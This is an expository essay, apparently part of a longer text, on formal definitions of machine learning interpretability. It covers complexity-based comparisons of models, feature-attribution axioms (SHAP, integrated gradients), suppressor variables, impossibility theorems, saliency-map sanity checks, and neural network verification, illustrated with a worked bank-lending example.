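In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared whole classes of models, such as all decision trees or all neural networks, by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. They did not include the user in their definition. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that every feature and every decision is either yes or no.

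Suppose another bank records whether an applicant has a steady job (j), owns a home (o), has savings (s) and has ever paid late (l), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It lends when

4j + 2o + s − 3l ≥ 3

A model like this, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold, is a perceptron. One applicant has a job and a home but no savings, and has never paid late. He scores 6 and gets the loan.

One question, which Barceló and colleagues call "minimum change required", is how few of his features would have to change to reverse the decision. The answer is one, since without the job he would score 2.

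Another question, called minimum sufficient reason, is how few of his features are enough to guarantee the loan, whatever the others are. His job isn't enough by itself, because somebody with a job, a late payment, no home and no savings scores only 1. A job and a clean payment record are enough, because the score is then at least 4. None of his other features is enough alone either, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features.

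The last question, counting completions, is how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to a loan when some are fixed. If we fix only that the applicant has a job, the other three features have eight combinations, and six of them lead to a loan. If all eight are equally likely, an applicant with a job has a three-in-four chance of getting a loan.

With four features there are only 16 possible applicants, so anyone can answer these questions by listing them. Listing them is infeasible with a hundred features, so it matters whether a faster method exists. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Barceló and colleagues define one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another for a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for the first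 than for the second.

The easiest problems here can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check but may be very hard to find or rule out. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since researchers expect them to stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. A #P-complete problem requires counting the solutions, which researchers believe is even harder.

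The results cover perceptrons, multilayer perceptrons (neural networks with hidden units like h₁ and h₂) and decision diagrams. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on the same path.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
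| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Sufficient reasons are easy to find in a perceptron because each feature moves the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. A program can rank the features and add the strongest ones until the remaining features could not reverse the decision. For the applicant with a job and a home, the job counts for 4 points, the clean record for 3 and the home for 2, so the program picks the job and the clean record. A tree has no such ranking, because a feature may matter on one branch and not on another, and a program may have to search through many combinations. Neural networks are harder because they can imitate any logical circuit, so checking whether some change would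 reverse a network's decision can amount to solving an arbitrary logic puzzle.

These results largely support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. The exception is counting completions, which is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. Even then, a program can efficiently approximate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer perceptron. Trees are more interpretable than linear models for counting completions, but less so for finding the smallest sufficient reason.

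Barceló and colleagues needed a finer theory to compare shallow networks with deep ones. They used parameterized complexity, which separates the effect of one small quantity, such as the number of changes allowed, from that of the model's size. If an unproved assumption of that theory holds and the precision of the weights is limited, networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 layers for the minimum-change question. The proof doesn't show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 12.

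The questions so far have been local, because each concerns a single applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also studies global versions. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision for every applicant, whatever the values of the other features. In a linear model, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient for one applicant, but checking whether it is sufficient for every applicant is coNP-complete. At the second bank, savings count for only one point, so they can change a decision only if the other features add up to exactly 2, as they do for a homeowner with no job who has never paid late. With a hundred features and awkward weights, finding out whether any combination reaches the required total can be extremely hard.

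Trees show the opposite pattern for the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete to find for a single decision but takes only polynomial time for the whole tree. Global reasons are also easier to find than local ones for neural networks, although the problem is still coNP-complete. Bassan and colleagues showed that a single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped, whereas a whole model has only one, so a program has much less to search. However, counting completions is as hard locally as globally, both for linear models and for trees, so we can't call linear models locally interpretable and trees globally interpretable in general.

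A small change in the question can change how hard it is to answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, for decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, while finding one from which no feature can be dropped takes only polynomial time. The second task also becomes NP-hard if the features only have to make the decision likely instead of guaranteeing it.

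### Computing cost and human effort

One objection is that worst-case computing time is a poor measure of how hard a model is for people to understand. A complexity result describes how computing time grows across a whole class of models, not how difficult any particular model is. The first bank's network belongs to the class with the worst results in the table, yet a clerk can work out its scores by hand. A perceptron with 10,000 features belongs to a class for which a program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for any decision, but nobody will be able to use that reason if it contains 3,000 features.

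The worst cases may also be rare in practice, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest looking for the properties that make a model hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) later does this for decision trees and rule-based models, on the grounds that the results determine which methods can scale to real systems. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines ensembles, in which several models produce a joint decision. For a fixed number of decision trees, a program can find a sufficient reason with no removable features in polynomial time, although the exponent may grow with the number of trees.

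Computing time still matters to people indirectly. If a regulator required the bank to send every applicant the smallest sufficient reason for its decision, the bank would need a program to find it. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no program can do that quickly for every tree or every neural network. Complexity is therefore a good measure of whether software can be guaranteed to find an explanation quickly, but it doesn't measure whether an applicant will understand the letter.

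Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say they are studying how a formal notion correlates with folk wisdom about interpretability, and they admit that their result depends on which questions they choose. The match with folk wisdom is encouraging but weak evidence for the definition, because one purpose of defining interpretability was to test that folk wisdom.

### Descriptions checked piece by piece

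In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. They call a model explainable if it has an explanation that is accurate, that the audience can understand and that achieves the purpose.

They then propose a test that regulators could use. It treats the model as a graph whose arrows carry numbers from one operation to the next. Somebody annotates part of the graph with a hypothesis about what that part does and evidence for it. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and seeing what changes, as long as the audience accepts that kind of evidence. The hypothesis can be much simpler than the evidence. For example, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart, without being able to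 read the clinical trials.

Annotations must cover every part of the model and explain how the parts combine. Suppose one part of a medical model calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure. A reader who understands both still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them.

The first bank's network meets this definition. Two annotations describe h₁ and h₂ in plain language, and a third gives the score as h₁ minus twice h₂, minus 20. The formulas are the evidence for these annotations. The network failed the ten-leaf definition, but this definition doesn't require rewriting it as a tree.

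Merry and colleagues describe the test as sufficient but not necessary. A model that passes is explainable, but one that fails may just not have been explained yet. Passing also doesn't show that what the model has learned is true. A fully annotated pneumonia model could include the accurate statement that asthma lowers the predicted risk, even if asthma doesn't lower the actual risk. A feature attribution would not pass by itself, because a list of scores isn't a hypothesis about what the model does, though it could be evidence for one.

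Their main example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has 12 predictors and three interactions between them. Merry and colleagues wrote an annotation for each predictor, four more for groups such as demographics and treatments, and one for the whole model. The annotation for age, for example, uses the model's coefficient to show that each extra year raises the risk by about 7 or 8 per cent. They drafted the annotations with generative AI and checked them by hand against the original publications. They wrote the explanation for academics familiar with predictive models, and the evidence that it works for this audience is that readers of the paper can verify it. This doesn't show that a doctor or a patient would find it useful, and Merry and colleagues say their framework doesn't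 address how useful an explanation is.

A regression with five features easily meets the criterion, because a reader can understand that five known effects add up. A regression with 10,000 features is harder to classify. Each feature can have a true annotation, and another annotation can state that all 10,000 effects add up. Merry and colleagues accept that this explanation is well formed but call it vacuous, since it wouldn't help most audiences. They conclude that such a model probably isn't explainable unless its features fall into meaningful groups. But their formal criterion requires only a well-formed explanation, so the model meets it. The criterion leaves out the requirement, in their earlier definition, that an explanation serve an audience and a purpose.

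They reject dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Even a small one with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2^336, or about 1.4 × 10^101, possible sets of connections. They argue that nobody could search all of these for meaningful parts. But the 10,000-feature regression has far more sets of connections, and people can describe it without searching them. The number rules out an exhaustive search, but a good description could still exist, and researchers might find it some other way.

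A dense network could even pass the formal criterion in the same empty way as the large regression. Somebody could annotate each unit as "adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero" and state that each layer passes its results to the next. Every annotation would be true, and together they would cover the whole network. Ruling this out requires judging whether the user has learned anything, as it did with the translation that ran the network itself.

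### One large decision tree

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a decision tree that has 5,000 leaves and reaches each decision after about 13 yes-or-no questions. With a printout of the tree, a clerk can work out its decision for every applicant. Under Barbiero and colleagues' original definition, the tree is completely interpretable to her if following a printout counts as her inference. If she has to predict decisions from memory, it is interpretable only for the branches she remembers.

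The later definitions depend on whether the clerk can reason about such a tree. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives the example of a well-defined rule with a thousand conditions, which no person could process. Every path in the bank's tree is far shorter, so the clerk can reason about any single decision, though not about the whole tree at once. The tree's conditions must also use quantities she understands, such as income and debt.

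Under Barceló and colleagues' definition, the 5,000-leaf tree belongs to the same class as a ten-leaf tree. A computer can quickly find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, check a proposed sufficient reason or count completions. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees in general, though it may be easy for this one. The definition doesn't account for the tree's size, which is the difference a human reader would notice first.

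The tree meets Merry and colleagues' criterion with one annotation for each path and another stating that exactly one path applies to each applicant. They regard that last statement as a simple and comprehensible account of how the paths combine, but it is about as informative as the statement that 10,000 effects add up, which they dismissed. To be consistent, they would have to judge both models by what a particular audience needs. A refused applicant needs only her own path, which she can read in a minute. A regulator who wants to know whether a higher income ever hurts an applicant would get little help from 5,000 annotations, but a program could check this by comparing the tree's leaves in pairs.

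## What would make a feature-importance score correct

A bank that keeps its network instead of switching to a readable model can still send each applicant feature scores, but it needs a way to judge whether the scores are correct. The crude method of setting one feature at a time to zero gave the refused applicant's three features a total of −110 points, yet setting all three to zero at once changes her score by only 35 points. One reason is that the penalty h₂ lowers her score by 50 points, and the method attributes all 50 to debt and 40 of the same 50 also to late payments.

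Researchers tried to rule out such lists with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable division of the credit ought to have.

### Dividing the credit

The best-known axioms come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint profit fairly among the players who earned it. In feature attribution, the features are the players. We start from a reference applicant, change her features one at a time into those of the applicant we want to explain, and record how much each change moves the score. The result depends on the order of the changes, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average over all possible orders:

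φⱼ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have been changed. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose the reference applicant earns 60, owes 20 and has never paid late, which gives her a score of 20. Changing her late payments to two lowers her score by 20 points if her debt is still 20, but by 40 points if her debt has already risen to 35. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so the Shapley value of late payments is −30. The same method gives −35 for debt and −10 for income. The three values add up to −75, the difference between the reference score of 20 and the refused applicant's −55.

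Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They required the scores to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the reference output add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score doesn't fall. Their theorem is that only Shapley values have all three properties. The printed formula contains a slip, since its weights require the factorial of −1 when every feature is present. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives correct weights and a proof of uniqueness.

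Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, divides the credit differently. It moves from a baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, changing every feature at once, and averages the slope of the output along the way:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt

With the same reference applicant as the baseline, the penalty h₂ starts two-sevenths of the way along the line. The scores are −10 for income, −36.4 for debt and −28.6 for late payments, which again add up to −75.

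One axiom behind integrated gradients is sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, while a feature that the function doesn't depend on must get zero. The plain gradient, which is the slope at the input, violates the first requirement. Take an applicant who earns 30, owes 35 and has never paid late, and use as the baseline someone who earns 60 but is otherwise identical. The model's outputs for them are −30 and −5. The gradient for income is zero, because h₁ stays at zero when the applicant's income changes slightly, but integrated gradients gives income −25.

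The axioms therefore determine how to divide a difference between two outputs among the features, but somebody still has to choose the baseline. If the refused applicant's baseline has zero for every feature, integrated gradients gives her income a score of +50 instead of −10. Both scores are correct, since her income is above zero and below 60. She can't learn from either score whether a higher income would get her the loan, or whether people with higher incomes are more likely to repay.

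### Features that carry no information

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that axioms such as sensitivity are useful checks but object that they leave out correctness. Many methods, they argue, are defined only by their algorithms, so importance is whatever the algorithm returns and no result can be wrong. They propose a condition that a result can fail, the statistical association property:

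if feature xⱼ gets a non-zero score, then xⱼ is not statistically independent of the target y

The target is what the model is supposed to predict, such as whether a borrower repays, not the model's output. The condition allows a feature associated with the target to get a score of zero.

Their simplest counterexample has the form X₁ = Y − X₂. For example, a scale might read below an object's true weight, Y, by an error X₂ that varies with the temperature and has nothing to do with the object. A second sensor measures this error. If the object weighs 500 grams and the error is 30 grams, the scale's reading, X₁, is 470. The best model adds the two measurements to get exactly Y, so each has a coefficient of 1. The error alone gives no information about the object's weight, but a reader might infer from the equal coefficients that it is as informative as the reading.

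X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model would use age to correct the reading.

Their other example adds randomness. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is Y plus noise with variance 0.8, and the second is pure noise with variance 0.5. The two noises have a correlation of 0.8. The best linear model subtracts some of the second feature from the first. The right ratio of the weights is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.01, and after scaling so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are

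w₁ ≈ 0.70 and w₂ ≈ −0.71

The suppressor gets slightly more weight than the only informative feature. This weight is justified because using the suppressor alongside the informative feature reduces the model's error rate from about 13 per cent to about 3 per cent.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what popular methods return for this model. The table applies its results to an input with X₁ = 1.5 and X₂ = 0.5. The paper's printed formula for integrated gradients mistakenly includes squares, so the table's entry for that method uses the correct expression for a linear model, the weight times the distance from the baseline.

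| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | −0.71 |
| LIME | Weight in a linear model fitted nearby | Proportional to −0.71 |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output at this value of the feature | −0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Average slope times distance | −0.36 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | Shapley value | −0.36 |
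| SHAP, allowing for correlations | Shapley value | −0.06 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Raise X₂ by 0.50 |
| Pixel flipping | Extra squared error without the feature | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Extra squared error after shuffling the feature | 0.51 |

All of them fail the association property. Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass scores backwards through a network, usually fail too, because for a linear model they reduce to the weights. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because with different variances the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

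Researchers also commonly measure faithfulness by pixel flipping, in which they remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and see whether the predictions get worse. Here, removing the suppressor does make the predictions worse, so an explanation would score higher for highlighting it.

The problem in this example doesn't come from the opacity of neural networks, because the model is linear and anyone can read its two weights. The weights describe how to combine the features, and the best combination depends on how the features are related. If the two noises were independent, a large second weight would mean that the second feature carried information of its own. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose. They extend this conclusion to generalised additive models and point out that a model with few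 features may still include a suppressor.

These mistakes can affect decisions. Suppose a hiring test scores women ten points too low for reasons unrelated to how well they work. The best model adds the ten points back, so sex gets a non-zero score even though it has no association with performance. A regulator who treats that score as proof of discrimination is mistaken, because the model is correcting the test's error. A radiologist might likewise reject a good cancer model because it highlights tissue she knows to be healthy.

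Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know and state that need as a formal problem before designing a method to solve it. Researchers would then analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with a known answer, leaving robustness and other secondary qualities for last. Moshkovitz and colleagues argued similarly for stating goals first. The suppressor examples strengthen this argument because they show established methods giving answers that many users would misinterpret.

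### Describing the model or describing the data

A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores in the table are correct because the model multiplies X₂ by −0.71, and an explanation of the model should report this whatever the data are like. The disagreement would then be about what the scores describe.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examined this choice inside the Shapley formula. Computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. The interventional version draws them from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's values for the features in S, so it may run the model on combinations of features that no real person could have. The observational version draws them from people whose values for the features in S resemble the applicant's. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times the difference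 between its value and its mean.

A linear model was trained to predict death within five years, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero observational score, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. The observational score is wrong as a description of the model, but it could help someone who suspects that a model is using permitted features as a stand-in for a forbidden one.

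Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring features with the population average. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by their interventional scores. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model those scores measure how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. The experiment also measured only the predicted risk. Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that improves a prediction may not improve the real outcome, as when a doctor treats a symptom but not the disease.

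In the second task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. But interventional scores did about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours.

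Interventional scores suit a developer who wants to know which inputs the software reads, and they may suit an applicant who only cares about the bank's score. A biologist choosing genes to test needs scores that reflect the data. The regulator in the hiring example needs to know both whether the model uses sex and whether it uses it to exploit a difference or to remove one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

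The reply refutes any claim that the association property defines correctness for every purpose. But it doesn't show that SHAP describes the data correctly, because the observational version also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, though a smaller one. A method can share credit with informative features that the model ignores and still give credit to uninformative features that the model uses.

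### Whether the criterion led to a better method

Some methods give the suppressor a score of zero. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with random noise, the suppressor's covariance is 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711, which is zero apart from rounding. Wilming and colleagues found that the other methods that give the suppressor zero also use the statistics of the training data.

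*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to networks. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear model like LIME's. It then reports how strongly each feature varies with the linear model's output across training examples near the input, instead of reporting the model's weights.

One example uses two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is positive when the signals have the same sign. The best classifier recovers the signals by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). For an input with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 0.5, the slopes for the three features are proportional to 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient gives x₃, which contains only the disturbance, the same importance as x₁. In the linear model with these slopes as weights, the covariance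 of x₃ with the output is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1, which is zero.

This calculation uses covariances from the whole population. In a very narrow neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so PatternLocal returns roughly the original weights. The neighbourhood has to be wide enough to reveal the shared disturbance.

The example also exposes a gap in the association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about whether the two signals have the same sign. Read literally, the property therefore requires a score of zero for all three features, although x₁ and x₂ together are informative. Gjølbye and colleagues count non-zero scores for x₁ and x₂ as correct, so they are using a broader criterion than the published one. Geneticists looking for interacting genes would also need a broader criterion. One possible criterion is whether a feature belongs to a smallest group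 that is jointly associated with the target, which would include x₁ and x₂ and exclude x₃.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 synthetic images, in which T and L shapes determined the class and the background was noise. Because they had placed the shapes, they knew which pixels mattered. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated against uncorrelated noise. With moving shapes and correlated noise, simple edge detectors, which ignore the network, did as well as PatternLocal or better.

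They also used brain scans with artificial lesions. In the table, distance measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the other columns give the share of importance that falls outside them. Lower values are better in every column. "Top" includes only regions with a score above 0.9.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top | Share outside, all regions | Share outside, top |
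|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

PatternLocal ranks second to last when all regions are included, but has the smallest distance when only the top regions are. Integrated gradients has a lower share outside the lesions than PatternLocal in both cases, though its result for the top regions varies greatly from scan to scan. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

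Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings by comparing the explanations with the known answers on a separate set of images. A hospital couldn't do that, because it wouldn't already know which pixels mattered. It would also need representative training data, with the scans lined up in a similar way. Formalising the problem produced a method with a real advantage on data containing suppressors, but nobody yet knows how much of that advantage would remain in practice.

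### What the axioms leave open about the model

Even if attribution only has to describe the model, an applicant can't count on the scores from a large family of methods to show whether a small rise in her income would help her application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024).

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear in the theorem's sense if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

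The user wants to tell apart two ways the model might behave near an input, such as rising or falling with income, and may apply any rule to the scores. Sensitivity here is a statistical term, unrelated to the axiom of the same name. If the rule is looking for a fall, its sensitivity is how reliably it detects one, and its specificity is how reliably it avoids reporting one when the output rises. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in the class. The theorem is that

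specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must contain functions that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't.

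The central idea works with one feature. Suppose an applicant earns 50 and the baseline income is 60. For incomes i between 45 and 55, one model gives i − 50 and another gives 50 − i. Outside that range, their formulas change so that both give 20 at an income of 60. By completeness, income gets the same score from both models, 0 − 20 = −20. But an extra 2 of income raises the applicant's result under the first model and lowers it under the second. If both models gave 0 at an income of 60, the score would be zero under both, even though each responds to every small change in her income. For more features, the construction uses models that ignore every feature except income, and linearity keeps the score for income the same.

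The plain gradient, which fails the sensitivity axiom, gives +1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient always detects whether an output responds to a feature, as long as the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients uses the model's behavior far from the input, which helps it satisfy its axioms but makes its scores unreliable near the input.

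A worst-case impossibility result might have little bearing on the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard data sets. They compared the scores with the effect of changing a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding which direction of change helped and at detecting whether a feature mattered. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was comparable to guessing.

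Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit.

These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' loan experiment. That experiment used a linear model, which the theorem excludes, and moved each feature all the way to its average, which is close to what the scores measure. The applicant is asking about a small rise in income instead. The bank can answer that by running the network again with a slightly higher income, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated query once someone has stated the question exactly. A guarantee that a higher income never hurts would also partly answer the question, because it would rule out the second of the two models.

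Correlated features cause a further problem, even for someone who wants only a ranking. Two equally accurate models may rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so any single ranking that places one above the other must be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version in four lines and checks it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A bank that retrains its network every month could therefore send identical applicants different lists of reasons in different months, each faithful to the network that produced it.

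### A test that needed no definition

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues had already found serious faults in some attribution methods without defining a correct explanation. They studied methods that colour the pixels of an image by importance, and reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network unless it depends on what the network has learned.

They tested this by comparing a trained network's maps with those of a network whose learning they had disrupted. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in successive layers until none of the originals remained. In the data test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had nothing real to learn about the classes. They measured similarity partly by whether the two maps ranked the pixels in the same order.

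*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced maps that hardly depended on the network's weights or the labels, although both methods had performed well on other measures. A map that mostly traces the edges in a photograph can look like a sensible explanation even when the network's weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights.

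Researchers still use the parameter test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier whose maps are part of its design. But passing the test is weak evidence that a score is correct. Adebayo and colleagues explained the test with a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights and so changes whenever the weights do. The model with the suppressor has the same form, so its gradient passes the test even though it gives the uninformative feature a score of −0.71.

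Even failure is harder to interpret than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images containing two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them, so they knew which object the map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. The original test did not require a definition of a correct map, but the researchers needed images with a known correct answer to determine whether that test had been fair to guided backpropagation.

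## What a proof about a neural network establishes

A one-sentence proof was enough to show that the bank's small network met the regulator's demand that a higher income never hurt an applicant. For a large network, a verifier has to search for a proof by calculation. The user supplies the network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the set gives a forbidden output. If the claim is false, the verifier tries to find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that gives a forbidden output. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

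In the regulator's specification, each input is a pair of applicants who differ only in income, and the forbidden outputs are those that give the richer applicant the lower score. The usual specification for image classifiers is local robustness. Its inputs are all the pictures that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and its forbidden outputs are the wrong labels. Researchers care about local robustness because tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it.

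### Bounding and branching

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the specification is that y is never negative. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lower and an upper bound for each part. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the first term. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second term lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

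These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. For y to reach −1, the inputs would have to sum to 0 and differ by 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two terms as if they had separate inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating what a network might do, though they work well in practice.

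A better bound keeps the inputs in the formula. The first term equals x₁ + x₂, since that sum is never negative. The second term bends at zero, but it never rises above the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 when the difference is between −1 and 1. So

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This is closer, but still negative. Branching closes the gap by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second term is x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0. If x₁ < x₂, the second term is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0. These cases cover every input, so y is never negative.

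The first term needed no split because x₁ + x₂ never changes sign. Each unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases. Good bounds reduce this number because a verifier can stop splitting a case once the bounds prove the specification there. A wider range of inputs leaves more signs undecided, which is one reason so many specifications allow only tiny changes to the input.

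A person could prove the same fact without splitting it into cases. Since x₂ is never negative, x₁ − x₂ is never more than x₁ + x₂, so the second term can't exceed the first. Unlike the two-case proof, this one requires some insight into the network. Researchers have used such insights to shorten proofs of average accuracy.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Early verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed 45 networks with 300 hidden units each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this if it is close and on a collision course.

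Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex can't represent a unit that replaces negative sums with zero. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows values that don't match the unit's rule. It corrects these mismatches one at a time and splits a unit into cases only occasionally. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so they expected poor performance in the worst case.

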